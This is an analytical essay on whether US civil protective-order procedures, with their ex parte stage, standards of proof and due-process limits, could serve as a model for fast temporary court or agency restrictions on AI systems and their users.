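# Protective Orders as a Model for Fast Temporary Restrictions on AI Systems

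## Protective orders and the idea of copying them for AI

A protective order, which many courts call a restraining order, is a civil court order in which a judge tells one person to stay away from, or stop harming, another. Its aim is to prevent further injury rather than punish past injury, and no prosecutor has to charge anyone with a crime first. The procedure is faster than most court proceedings. A judge can issue a short-term order within about a day, based on one person's sworn account, before the other person knows that anyone has asked for it. Lawyers call this an ex parte order because the judge hears only the side requesting it. A hearing with both sides follows within weeks.

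American states wrote these laws to fill a gap that criminal law left in domestic violence cases. Finn (1989) surveyed the statutes in *Statutory Authority in the Use and Enforcement of Civil Protection Orders* and found one in every state except Arkansas and New Mexico. Finn explained that intimidation and harassment are often not yet crimes, and that a shove may leave too little evidence for a charge. Many victims did not want their partner in jail, either because they feared retaliation or because the household lived on his wages. Prosecution also tended to leave the couple living together until the trial, while a civil order could remove him from the house immediately.

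Artificial intelligence can raise a similar problem. Someone has reason to fear harm from an AI system, or from a person using one, but establishing the facts will take months. Could a court or an agency impose a short restriction now and sort out the facts afterwards? No published proposal that makes exactly this comparison has turned up, so the question remains to be tested and has no established supporters or opponents.

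News about AI often uses "protective order" in another legal sense, to mean an order that keeps documents in a lawsuit confidential rather than one that protects someone's personal safety. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* covers orders of this kind, including one that stops the parties to a case from uploading the documents they exchange to public AI tools.

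### The life of one order

In an invented example, Helen Marsh of Fresno, California, asks for a protective order against Paul Dyer, whom she left in March. She is the petitioner, and Dyer, whom the order would restrain, is the respondent. Since she left, he has phoned her thirty times a night and waited outside her office, and one evening he shoved her against a car.

Marsh describes what happened on a court form and signs it under oath. She pays no fee and needs no lawyer, according to California Courts' *Domestic violence restraining orders in California*, a self-help guide for the public. She also does not need a witness or a police report. A judge may act on her written statement alone, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Judges Guide to Restraining Orders* (2023). The shove is not essential to her case, because harassment alone can be enough, as can coercive control,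 a pattern of behavior that unreasonably interferes with a person's free will and liberty.

A judge reads the form the same day, or on the next court day if Marsh files late. By design, Dyer isn't told, because notifying him could put Marsh at significant risk, as the Judicial Council of California warns. If the judge finds "reasonable proof" of a past act of abuse in the form, the judge signs a temporary order. It can forbid contact, require Dyer to stay a set number of yards away, remove him from a shared home and make him give up his guns. If the judge refuses, the judge must give written reasons, and Marsh still gets her hearing. She may prefer to cancel it, since she would have to face Dyer in court with no order in place.

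Next, someone has to deliver the papers to Dyer, which lawyers call service. The usual deadline is five days before the hearing. The papers may be the first he hears of the matter, and he must already obey them. If he doesn't, the police can arrest him and he can face a criminal charge, although no court has yet heard his side.

The court holds the hearing within 21 days of the temporary order, or 25 if it finds good cause for delay, and the temporary order lasts only until the hearing. Dyer can now present evidence and bring a lawyer. The judge either dismisses the case or issues a longer order, which in California can run for up to five years.

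Other states follow the same sequence with different time limits. In Massachusetts, the two-sided hearing must take place within ten court business days, under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *209A Guideline 5:00* (209A is the chapter of state law on abuse orders). If the respondent appears, the temporary order carries "no weight" and the two sides argue everything afresh, a rule restated in the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *R.N. v. Y.G* (2024). If the respondent does not appear, the temporary order continues, under the text in Justia's *2023 Massachusetts General Laws* (2023).

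The consequences for a respondent are heavy for a civil case. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Notice to Defendant Regarding c. 209A Abuse Prevention (Restraining) Order* states that he may have to leave a home he owns, and that a breach can bring up to two and a half years in jail. Only a judge can change the terms, so a respondent who returns at the petitioner's invitation still breaches the order. When the longer order expires, a court can extend it or make it permanent, and the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *209A Guideline 6:08* does not require a new incident of abuse for the court to do so.

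The procedure is therefore easy to start, and the respondent's main protection is that the one-sided stage expires quickly. Any copy that was just as easy to start but had no expiry date would be much harsher.

### How sure, and sure of what

Every decision in Marsh's case depends on how convinced the judge has to be, which is set by a standard of proof. American law has several standards, ranked from least to most demanding. The meanings below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026). The percentages come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated the standards into numbers.

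| Standard | In plain words | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch | A feeling without specific facts | Too weak even for a police stop | not asked |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing | A brief stop or pat-down | 42% |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | An arrest or a search warrant | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely true than not | Most civil cases | 54% |
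| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Ending a parent's rights | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Firmly convinced | A criminal conviction | 90% |

US Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote in *Addington v. Texas* that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". Under the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard, the two sides share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

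A single procedure can use more than one standard of proof. In Massachusetts, a petitioner must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence to get a protective order, but a respondent who later wants a judge to end it must meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence to show that she no longer needs it.

The averages in the table hide how much the judges disagreed about some standards. They mostly agreed on preponderance, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 5 points. The deviation was about 17 points for probable cause and more than 22 for reasonable suspicion. Another phrase in the survey, "substantial probability", had an average of 55% and a deviation of nearly 18 points. Judges apply these looser standards by themselves, before any trial. The exact figures deserve little trust because the judges came from training conferences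 and not from a random sample, but the pattern is a problem for any fast procedure. Quick decisions tend to rest on phrases like these, and two judges reading the same papers may be applying different tests.

A standard of proof sets how sure a judge must be of a proposition, but not what the proposition is. Most of the confusion about "low standards" for emergency orders comes from mixing up the two. For example, a doctor can be almost certain that a patient has a one-in-ten chance of a stroke. The high certainty doesn't contradict the modest risk, because the doctor is certain about the size of the risk.

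Massachusetts' *209A Guideline 3:06* requires a petitioner for an ex parte order to prove by a preponderance that there is "a substantial likelihood of immediate danger of abuse". The guideline gives no number, but suppose a judge takes "substantial likelihood" to mean at least a one in four chance. The judge then has to find it more likely than not that the chance of abuse is at least one in four, and can properly grant the order while believing that abuse would probably not have happened without it.

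The standard of proof is the same at the emergency and later hearings, but the judge decides a different question at each. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *258E Guideline 6:00*, which covers the related orders against harassment, the judge first decides whether there is a substantial likelihood of immediate danger of harassment, and at the later hearing whether the petitioner "is suffering from harassment". Both findings require a preponderance of the evidence. The emergency order is therefore not simply easier to get. Finn noted that most statutes of the 1980s required more danger for an ex parte order than for a lasting one, because only an emergency could justify proceeding without the respondent. However, the evidence is thinner at the emergency stage. The judge hears only one side, and in Massachusetts that side may repeat what other people said, such as a doctor's remark about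 a concussion, which the ordinary rules of evidence might exclude.

For AI, this means that "proof on a preponderance that the system is dangerous" leaves most of the standard undefined. Someone still has to specify what the danger is, who must be at risk, how soon the harm must be expected and how likely it must be.

### The appeal of a quick order, and the worry

The case for copying the procedure starts with timing. A lawsuit can take years to reach judgment, and a regulation can take as long to write, while people can use a public AI system at any hour. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, also keeps going until a person stops it.

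A temporary court order can restrict the use of an AI tool. *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a case in which a company sued a former employee and his new firm over trade secrets. The company obtained a temporary restraining order that barred them from using its information or AI tools built with it. In July 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California found that they had broken the order by continuing to run AI agents. The order was easy to apply because the plaintiff was protecting its own information and the people running the agents were in court. A similar order would be much harder to apply when the fear is that a chatbot is feeding a stranger's violent plans.

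An interim restriction is a temporary limit on an AI system, or on access to it, pending fuller review. Another reason to want one is that the provider, the company that runs the system and can switch it off, holds much of the evidence about whether the system is dangerous. A frightened person outside the company can seldom prove much on the first day. Marsh at least saw what Dyer did, while someone harmed through an AI system may have only a few screenshots and an inference about what happened.

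A procedure with no fee, no lawyer and no opponent in the room will sometimes give orders to people who should not have them. *Civil Protection Orders* (Finn and Colson, 1990), a guide for judges written for the US National Institute of Justice, recorded early complaints that the orders were "susceptible to fraud" and open to violations of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. These complaints do not show how often courts issued wrong orders. A former spouse might misuse an AI version to cut off a tool the other depends on for work, or a company might use it to keep a rival's product off the market for a month.

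Honest mistakes may be the larger problem. Marsh swears to things that happened to her, but a petitioner seeking a limit on an AI system will often be swearing to a guess about what the system can do or what someone else means to do with it.

### Two ways to restrict access

"Restricting access to AI" can mean cutting one person off from a system or withdrawing the system from everyone, and switching between these meanings in an argument quickly leads to errors.

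Cutting one person off is more like Marsh's order, since it responds to a fear about a particular individual. In 2026, a California court had OpenAI cut one user off from ChatGPT for three weeks, although The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) pointed out that the user was not a party to the case. In this kind of case, the judge must predict what a particular user will do with the tool.

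Withdrawing a system, as in the 2026 suspension of two of Anthropic's Claude models, has to rest on a claim about what any of its users could do with it or what it might do without a user's instruction. No single respondent's history can establish that. A judge can learn something about Dyer from a record of threats, but not whether a model can help a novice break into a hospital's computers.

A court or agency can make two kinds of error with either a protective order or a temporary AI restriction. It can impose the restriction when the feared danger is absent (a false positive) or refuse to impose it when the danger is real (a false negative).

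| Restriction | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting one person off | A harmless user loses the system | A dangerous user keeps it |
| Withdrawing the system from everyone | All users lose a system that did not pose the feared danger | A system that did pose it stays open to all |

These definitions depend on the danger at the time of the decision, not on what happened later. If a judge refuses an order against a respondent who means serious harm, the refusal is a false negative even if he breaks his leg the next morning and can't act. This makes errors hard to count. If Marsh gets her order and Dyer never comes near her again, the order may have stopped him, or he may have already lost interest, and the record looks the same either way. The record would be just as unclear for a chatbot user who lost access for three weeks and hurt nobody. A false negative, by contrast,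 sometimes ends in a visible injury, so anyone who judges such a procedure by its visible failures will tend to conclude that it grants too few orders.

A restriction can have two other drawbacks even when it is right about the danger. First, when a provider withdraws a dangerous system, the harmless majority of its users lose it too. With a popular system, that loss could exceed the harm from many mistaken cutoffs of single users. Second, the restriction may do little to reduce the danger, because the person can open a competing system that offers the same ability. The share of the danger that remains for this reason is the displacement. Marsh's order has less of this problem than an order that names one chatbot and leaves a determined user free to try another, since Dyer threatens her in particular and the order applies wherever he goes.

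## What must be proved at each stage

States differ on how sure a judge must be before issuing an ex parte order and on what the judge must be sure of. If Helen Marsh lived in Seattle or St. Louis instead of Fresno, the judge reading her form would have to answer a different question. The "low standard" for emergency orders is therefore several rules, and anyone who wants to copy one for AI has to choose among them.

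### Four versions of the emergency order

The table compares the ex parte stage in four states. The Washington wording comes from Washington Courts' *Chapter 7.105 RCW & RCW 9.41.800 et seq. Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2022), a guide to the state's statute. The Missouri wording comes from WomensLaw's *455.035. Protection orders--ex parte*, which reproduces the law. The Missouri time limit comes from the Domestic Violence Implementation Lab's *Interjurisdictional Service in Missouri* (2022).

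| State | How sure the judge must be | Of what | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Preponderance of the evidence | A substantial likelihood of immediate danger of abuse | Usually ten court business days |
| California (domestic violence) | "Reasonable proof" | A past act of abuse | Up to 21 days, or 25 for good cause |
| Washington | It "appears" from the petition and any other evidence | Past conduct that can justify an order; the petitioner must also allege that serious immediate harm or irreparable injury could result | Until the full hearing |
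| Missouri | "Good cause shown" | An immediate and present danger of domestic violence is enough | Up to 15 days after service |

Only Massachusetts uses a standard legal measure of proof at this stage. The other three use looser phrases, which leave more to the individual judge.

The larger difference is whether a temporary order can be based on past abuse or requires immediate danger. Suppose Dyer hit Marsh once, two years ago, and she has not heard from him since. A California judge would have to consider all the circumstances, but could still give her a temporary order. According to the Judicial Council of California, no statute requires the abuse to fall within a particular period, and the passage of time does not decide the matter by itself. A Massachusetts judge would probably refuse, because those facts do not suggest immediate danger.

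On other facts, Massachusetts can be the easier state for petitioners, because it doesn't require a specific incident of past violence. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts cites a case in which a man made thousands of calls to his former partner, left her 38 voicemails and followed her on vacation. He never explicitly threatened violence after the relationship ended, but the appeals court accepted that she reasonably feared physical harm.

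Washington's rule is the weakest of the four on future danger. Read literally, it requires the judge to see evidence of past conduct, but the petitioner only has to allege that serious harm "could" follow, and the judge does not have to find that harm likely. The judge keeps some discretion because the statute provides that the court "may" grant the order.

In Missouri, the 15-day limit starts only when someone serves the papers on the respondent, so an unserved order can stay in force for longer. The respondent may lose little in the meantime, though, since he doesn't know about the order.

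A state can also require more proof for some terms than for others. In California, a past act of abuse is enough for an order that tells Dyer not to contact Marsh. To make him leave a home they share, the judge needs evidence that he assaulted or threatened to assault her or someone in her care, that physical or emotional harm would otherwise result, and that she has a right to live there. A similar law for AI systems could require modest evidence to order a provider to preserve a user's chat logs, and much more to cut the user off.

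### What changes after the hearing

Washington's rule becomes stricter at the full hearing, where the petitioner must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the respondent has subjected her to domestic violence. If she does, the judge must issue an order, which normally lasts at least a year. She does not have to show that the violence was recent, according to Washington Courts' *Civil Protection Order (CPO) Tip Sheet*, a summary of the law for these cases.

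The hearing is still less demanding than a trial. Most rules of evidence need not apply, and a respondent can cross-examine the petitioner only if the judge decides the case requires it. The "more likely true than not" standard protects the respondent less when the judge applies it to written statements that nobody has questioned.

When a protective order is about to expire, Washington shifts the burden of proof to a respondent who opposes renewal. He must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that circumstances have changed substantially and that he will not resume the abuse. The petitioner does not have to prove that she is still afraid. A similar rule for AI would require a provider opposing renewal to prove that its system will not cause harm in future, which may be much harder than answering the original complaint. Anyone adapting the procedure to AI would need to decide separately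 who carries the burden at renewal, because that choice could turn a short restriction into a lasting one.

### Orders that require more

California uses a higher standard when the two people are not partners or relatives. Someone who wants a civil harassment order against a neighbor or a stranger needs clear and convincing evidence, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Bookout v. Nielsen* (2007). If Dyer had been Marsh's neighbor instead of her former partner, she would have needed stronger evidence at the hearing to stop the same phone calls.

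*Bookout* concerned a third kind of order, which protects older people. Rubalee Bookout, who was 78, lived with Ove Nielsen, a 70-year-old former lodger, in a house she had paid for. He screwed kitchen cabinets shut, locked her out while she walked her dog and, by her account, told her he would provoke her until she died. The trial judge ordered him out and said the evidence was clear and convincing. The appeals court upheld the order but ruled that the lower standard of a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough.

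The Los Angeles County Public Defender urged the court to require the higher standard for elder abuse, to match the rule for harassment. The judges refused, mainly because the legislature had written the higher standard into other laws and left it out of this one. California requires only a preponderance of the evidence unless a law provides otherwise. The judges also said that the legislature wanted to make it easier for older people to get help, and that a higher standard would work against that.

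The elder abuse law and the domestic violence law both ask for "reasonable proof" of past abuse, so *Bookout* suggests that this phrase means no more than a preponderance, although the decision concerned an elder abuse order made after a hearing. The case also shows that the standard can depend on the kind of relationship the legislature had in mind. Most disputes over AI would be between strangers, or between a person and a company, so California's harassment rule may be a closer model than the domestic violence rule that people usually cite.

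Gun-removal orders, which many states call extreme risk protection orders, resemble a restriction on AI access in another way, because the judge takes a dangerous tool from someone based on what that person may do with it. In Washington, the court has to find by a preponderance of the evidence that the respondent "poses a significant danger" of injuring himself or others if he has access to a gun. Other states, including Florida and Colorado, require clear and convincing evidence for a final order.

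Washington also makes gun-removal orders harder to renew than domestic violence orders. If the respondent contests the renewal, the court must find again, by a preponderance of the evidence, that he is dangerous. However, a respondent who wants to end the order early must prove that he is not dangerous.

### The ordinary test for an injunction

A protective order is a special kind of injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that wants to stop a rival's conduct while their lawsuit continues asks for a preliminary injunction, and the usual test is much harder than Marsh's. The US Supreme Court set it out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about the Navy's use of sonar near whales. The company has to show that:

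- it will probably win the lawsuit;
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not put right, if the court waits;
- the hardship it faces without the order outweighs the hardship the order would cause the other side; and
- the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that a mere possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. This matters for AI because many of the harms people fear from new systems are possible, but nobody can yet show that they are likely.

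Marsh does not have to meet most of this test. She doesn't have to predict the result of a later lawsuit, because her case is about the protective order itself. The judge also doesn't normally ask whether an order would be good for the public, because the legislature has, in effect, already decided that stopping domestic abuse is worth a short burden on one respondent.

Skipping the last two parts of the injunction test, the balance of hardships and the public interest, makes less sense when an order would withdraw an AI system from everyone. Those parts would require a judge to consider the people who use the system harmlessly, which a close copy of the protective order procedure would not require.

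For a temporary restraining order without notice, Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also requires sworn, specific facts that "clearly show" immediate and irreparable injury will happen before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to notify the other side and the reasons the court should not require notice. The applicant normally posts a bond too.

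*Ex Parte Domestic Violence Orders of Protection* (Taylor, Stoilkov and Greco, 2008) argues that many protective orders fall short of this. It cites an Illinois form on which a petitioner could justify not notifying the respondent by checking a box beside a ready-made statement. The statement was that notice would lead to more abuse, or that abuse was likely to recur before she could return to court. The form did not ask her for supporting facts.

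They wanted judges to write down what injury they expected and why it would be irreparable, and to notify the respondent whenever this was safe. Their examples were two composite cases from their own law school clinic, in which they believed a husband had obtained an order to gain an advantage over his wife. These cases show how someone could misuse the forms but not how often it happens. The proposal would add little work, though, since it requires only a few more sentences from the judge and nothing more from the petitioner.

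The rule about notice may matter even more for AI. Warning an AI company that someone wants to restrict its product would seldom create the kind of danger that warning Dyer could create for Marsh, and the company could often send a lawyer to a hearing the same day. Warning an individual user is riskier, because someone planning an attack might hurry or switch to another system. The case for a one-sided order is usually stronger against a user than against a company.

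### When a court may act before hearing both sides

The US Constitution limits how far a legislature can relax these rules. Due process usually requires notice and a hearing before government takes a person's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

- how important the private interest at stake is;
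- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help; and
- the government's own interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

*Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991, reproduced by FindLaw) shows how an ex parte procedure can fail this test. John DiGiovanni planned to sue Brian Doehr for assault and asked a court to attach Doehr's home for $75,000. An attachment is a legal claim that keeps property available to pay a future judgment. DiGiovanni supported the request with five one-sentence paragraphs, and a judge granted it two days later. Doehr learned of the attachment only after the sheriff had attached the house.

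Doehr did not have to move out, but the Supreme Court still considered the loss significant because an attachment can block a sale, damage a credit rating or put an existing mortgage into default. The Court also thought the risk of error was high, because a judge could not realistically estimate DiGiovanni's chance of winning from such a short, one-sided statement. Even a detailed statement would have given only his version of the fight, and there was no document to settle who was right, whereas a loan agreement might settle a dispute about a debt.

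DiGiovanni had little need for speed, because he had no existing claim on the house and did not allege that Doehr was about to sell or hide it. Connecticut could not object to the cost of a hearing beforehand, since it already promised a prompt one afterwards. The Court held unanimously that the procedure, as used against Doehr, was unconstitutional.

Much of the criticism in *Doehr* would also apply to Marsh's order. Her judge sees only one account of a shove, and Dyer could lose his home, not just the ability to sell it. The main difference is that Marsh may be attacked before the court can hold a hearing. That danger gives the court a reason to accept a higher risk of error for a few weeks, though it doesn't make her evidence any better. An interim restriction on AI based on evidence this thin would need an equally strong reason for speed.

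### The protective order that failed

Three years before *Doehr*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin examined a protective order law directly in *Blazel v. Bradley* (1988). In March 1987, Donna Blazel asked a Wisconsin judge for an order against her husband, Alvin. She described two assaults and gave the exact or approximate date of each. The judge signed an order that day. Alvin learned of it the next day, when it already barred him from a house he and Donna owned jointly. He later sued the judge.

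Chief Judge Crabb first considered the rare emergencies in which government can seize something without first holding a hearing, such as when officials seize poultry they believe is contaminated. Those cases involved an important public interest, a special need for speed and an official acting under a narrow law. Protective orders fit this pattern imperfectly, because a private person starts the case, the danger is mostly to one individual, and not every case is urgent. An agency's suspension of a hazardous AI system might fit the pattern better than Marsh does.

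Crabb then turned to the *Mathews* factors and to earlier cases about creditors who repossess goods. From these she concluded that a court has to hold a hearing first or provide at least four safeguards:

- a judge or similar officer takes part in the decision;
- the respondent gets a prompt hearing afterwards;
- the petitioner swears to detailed facts that she knows first-hand; and
- there is a risk of immediate and irreparable harm.

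Wisconsin's law clearly met the first two. It required that a judge or family court commissioner make the decision and that a hearing be held within seven days. It also required a sworn account of what happened, when and where it happened, and who did it. It did not explicitly require the petitioner to know these facts personally, but Crabb reasoned that only the victim could file a petition, and a victim would know what had happened to her.

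The law's text lacked the fourth safeguard, a requirement of imminent danger. Crabb thought only such danger could justify acting without hearing the respondent, because a court can otherwise wait and hear both sides. She studied the law's history, concluded that the legislature had meant to include the requirement, and upheld the law on that reading.

Alvin Blazel still won his own case. His wife Donna's sworn petition gave a detailed account of an assault about two weeks earlier but did not allege that she feared another one soon, so the order had violated his rights. The court declared this but awarded him no money, because judges are immune from damages for their judicial decisions. The case therefore does not support issuing an ex parte order on a history of harm alone.

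The safeguards also protect less in practice than they seem to, because a judge's part can be limited to reading a form. Alvin had argued that a judge should meet the petitioner, but Crabb held that the Constitution did not require it, although she thought it might be better. In the 13 such cases that a local lawyer had worked on, the court had issued every ex parte order on the petition alone, often without any contact between the judge and the petitioner.

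The first-hand rule would be the hardest to apply to AI. A man who received threats written with a chatbot could swear to the threats, but a claim that the chatbot could help thousands of strangers build a weapon would have to rest on tests. If the judge heard only one side, nobody would be there to challenge how the tests were done.

### How other courts have used these safeguards

Courts have mostly reached the same result as *Blazel*. Taylor and colleagues counted 12 states and the Virgin Islands where courts had upheld ex parte protective orders, and they found no successful challenge to an entire state scheme. The judges weighed the safeguards differently. A Pennsylvania court stressed that advance notice would increase the risk of violence. An Oklahoma court relied partly on the judge's chance to see the petitioner and any injuries, while Missouri's highest court pointed to the requirement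 to show an immediate and present danger.

The later hearing must be fair to both sides. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* of *Peterson v Peterson*, an unpublished Michigan case, an appeals court found nothing wrong with the ex parte order but sent the case back because the hearing on the husband's request to end the order had been one-sided. A hearing can also come too quickly. New Jersey's highest court ruled in *H.E.S. v. J.C.S.* (2003) that a ten-day deadline could not be enforced if it left the respondent without proper notice of the accusations or time to prepare a defense. An AI company might need even longer to answer a technical claim, so a very short deadline could hurt the company it is meant to protect.

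New York has gone further. In *Crawford v. Ally* (2021), an appeals court decided that a judge should hear evidence when a person claims that a temporary order would take away significant liberty or property, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Due Process and Temporary Orders of Protection*. A respondent who faces the loss of his home can therefore seek an evidentiary hearing before the final one.

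### What *Rahimi* decided

In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the most prominent recent case about protective orders, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a question about the right to bear arms, not how much proof a court needs to issue such an order.

Zackey Rahimi dragged his girlfriend to his car, shoved her inside so that her head hit the dashboard, and fired a gun as she fled. A Texas court issued a protective order against him in 2020, after he had notice and a chance to contest her account. The order included a finding that he posed "a credible threat" to the physical safety of his girlfriend or their child. Police later searched his home while investigating a series of shootings and found a pistol, a rifle and a copy of the order. Federal law makes it a crime for a person under this kind of order to have a gun, and Rahimi argued that the law violated the Second Amendment.

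The Court ruled against him, with only Justice Thomas dissenting. It held that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to another person's physical safety. Chief Justice Roberts compared the law to the old practice of surety, in which a magistrate could make a person suspected of future violence post a bond. Surety had limits that resemble those of a modern protective order. Under a nineteenth-century Massachusetts law on carrying weapons, the magistrate heard evidence and summoned the accused, who could answer the complaint. A bond could last no longer than six months at a time.

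The federal law also covers orders that forbid the use of physical force but contain no finding of a credible threat. The Court did not decide whether the government can disarm people based on such orders. It also did not set a standard of proof for the finding of a threat.

The federal ban upheld in *Rahimi* applies only if the respondent had notice of the hearing and an opportunity to take part, so Dyer's first temporary order would not trigger it. The Court did not rule on whether guns can be taken away at the ex parte stage, as state laws like California's require.

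## How the costs of error set the threshold

A judge can work out how sure to be before restricting someone by comparing how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the feared danger is real, H the harm that a restriction would avert if the danger is real, and C the harm done by restricting someone if it is not. H is then the harm from a false negative and C the harm from a false positive.

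1. If the judge refuses the restriction, the expected cost is p × H.
2. If the judge grants it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because the danger is absent with probability 1 − p.
3. Granting is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C.
4. Solving for p, the judge should grant when p is greater than C/(C + H).

The threshold is C/(C + H), where C is the harm from wrongly granting an order and H is the harm from wrongly refusing one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If refusing wrongly is nine times as bad as granting wrongly, it falls to 10%. If granting wrongly is three times as bad as refusing wrongly, it rises to 75%, close to what the trial judges surveyed in 2016 understood by "clear and convincing".

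In 1968, law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of teaching notes, his formula was P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility (badness) of acquitting a guilty person and Di is that of convicting an innocent one. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by Di gives the same threshold as above. One difficulty, according to the notes, is that a jury can't find someone partly guilty in proportion to the evidence. A court considering an interim restriction has more options because it can block one feature of an AI system instead of all of it.

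The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to H, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Kaplow (2012) pointed out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes usually make both mistakes worse. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason for a court to demand strong proof, although people often say they are.

The formula also shows what an existing standard implies about how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Suppose again that "substantial likelihood" in the Massachusetts test for an ex parte order means a one in four chance. A judge who is 51% sure that the chance of abuse is one in four, and otherwise thinks it is zero, can grant the order, even though the judge's overall probability of abuse is only about 13%. Granting it at that probability makes sense if wrongly refusing is at least seven times as bad as wrongly granting, which is plausible because an assault is much worse than having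 to stay away from someone for a few weeks.

### The formula in injunction cases

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, applied the same reasoning to injunctions in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (Posner, 1986). Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers, had told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. American Hospital Supply sued and got a preliminary injunction that kept the contract in force until trial. Posner upheld the injunction and wrote that a judge should grant one only if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning can therefore get an injunction if her harm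 would be more than one and a half times the defendant's.

Posner did not put numbers into the formula. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and he called the threatened loss substantial but hesitated to call it great. The manufacturer had filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. Judge Swygert, dissenting, thought the order might have helped destroy the company and doubted that anyone could ever measure P, Hp or Hd. Posner answered that the formula was a way to organize the familiar factors and was "not offered as a new legal standard".

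Swygert's doubt is serious. Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, observed that a court is usually as unsure of the harms as of who will win. If C is $1 million and H is anywhere from $1 million to $9 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% down to 10%. The formula is still useful because it shows which estimate the answer depends on.

Brooks (2023), in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies*, argues that Posner's multiplication makes no sense. Posner's P is the probability that the law favors the plaintiff, and lawmakers already weighed harms when they wrote the law, so a judge who weighs them again counts them twice. Brooks compares this to diagnosing obesity by multiplying a man's waist size by his body mass index. The objection has less force against a threshold for danger, where p is the probability of harm. Multiplying a harm by its probability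 is ordinary practice, and Brooks accepts it in negligence law.

Brooks also objects that a judge's job is to apply the law, not to do a private cost-benefit analysis, and this objection does apply to AI. In 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that required employees to be vaccinated or tested for Covid. The government expected the rule to save over 6,500 lives, while employers and states predicted it would cost billions of dollars. The Court refused to weigh one against the other and said that elected officials should do it. A court could give the same answer if asked to estimate a chatbot's value to millions of people. A legislature that wanted judges to use a low threshold would probably have to write it into a statute, as legislatures have in effect done for domestic violence.

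Without such a statute, some federal courts might reject a low threshold. Many courts use a "sliding scale", under which more serious harm can make up for weaker proof. Lynch reports in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* that a minority of federal appeals circuits abandoned this approach after the Supreme Court decided *Winter*.

### How a threshold changes behavior

The formula starts when a complaint reaches the judge. Kaplow argues that this leaves out most of what a standard of proof does, because people know the standard in advance and act on it. A low threshold deters harmful conduct, because people who engage in it expect to be caught, but it also chills harmless conduct that might be mistaken for it. The best threshold depends on how many people in each group would change their behavior, and the chance that a particular defendant did wrong is a poor guide to that.

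A stricter standard of proof could, surprisingly, lead to more mistaken findings against innocent people. If it weakens deterrence, more people do harm, the authorities open more investigations, and more innocent people come under suspicion.

The formula C/(C + H) leaves out how the threat of a restriction changes the behavior of AI providers. A provider that could lose its product for weeks over a complaint with little evidence would have a good reason to fix dangerous flaws early, but also a reason to make its chatbot refuse harmless questions about chemistry or medicines.

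Kaplow's critics mostly reply that courts could never find the information his approach needs. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, call the cost of this information "enormous (essentially, infinite)", since someone would have to measure the harms and benefits of every kind of activity and keep the figures up to date. They also think judges and juries do better by asking which side's story best explains the evidence than by estimating probabilities.

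In *Accuracy, Optimality, and the Preponderance Standard*, Pardo and Cheng (2015) argue for the existing rule, preponderance. They assume that a court doesn't know how common each kind of conduct is and should put accuracy ahead of social welfare. Under those assumptions, preponderance minimizes the larger of the two sides' chances of suffering an error. This argument is good for an ordinary lawsuit between two parties but weaker for an AI system with millions of users, because it compares how likely the errors are and ignores how much damage each would do.

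Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately. When an agency licenses a driver or approves a drug, the main question is what will happen if it says yes, and a rule much like the simple formula works well. For example, a driving examiner should require stronger evidence of safety for a license to carry hazardous materials than for an ordinary license. An interim restriction on AI is mainly this kind of decision. However, companies would still change their plans in anticipation of a restriction, just as they spend less effort looking for merger partners when they expect regulators to block the merger. Someone setting the threshold would therefore have to consider deterrence and chilling effects as well as the harms and benefits of the restriction itself.

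### When harmless users lose either way

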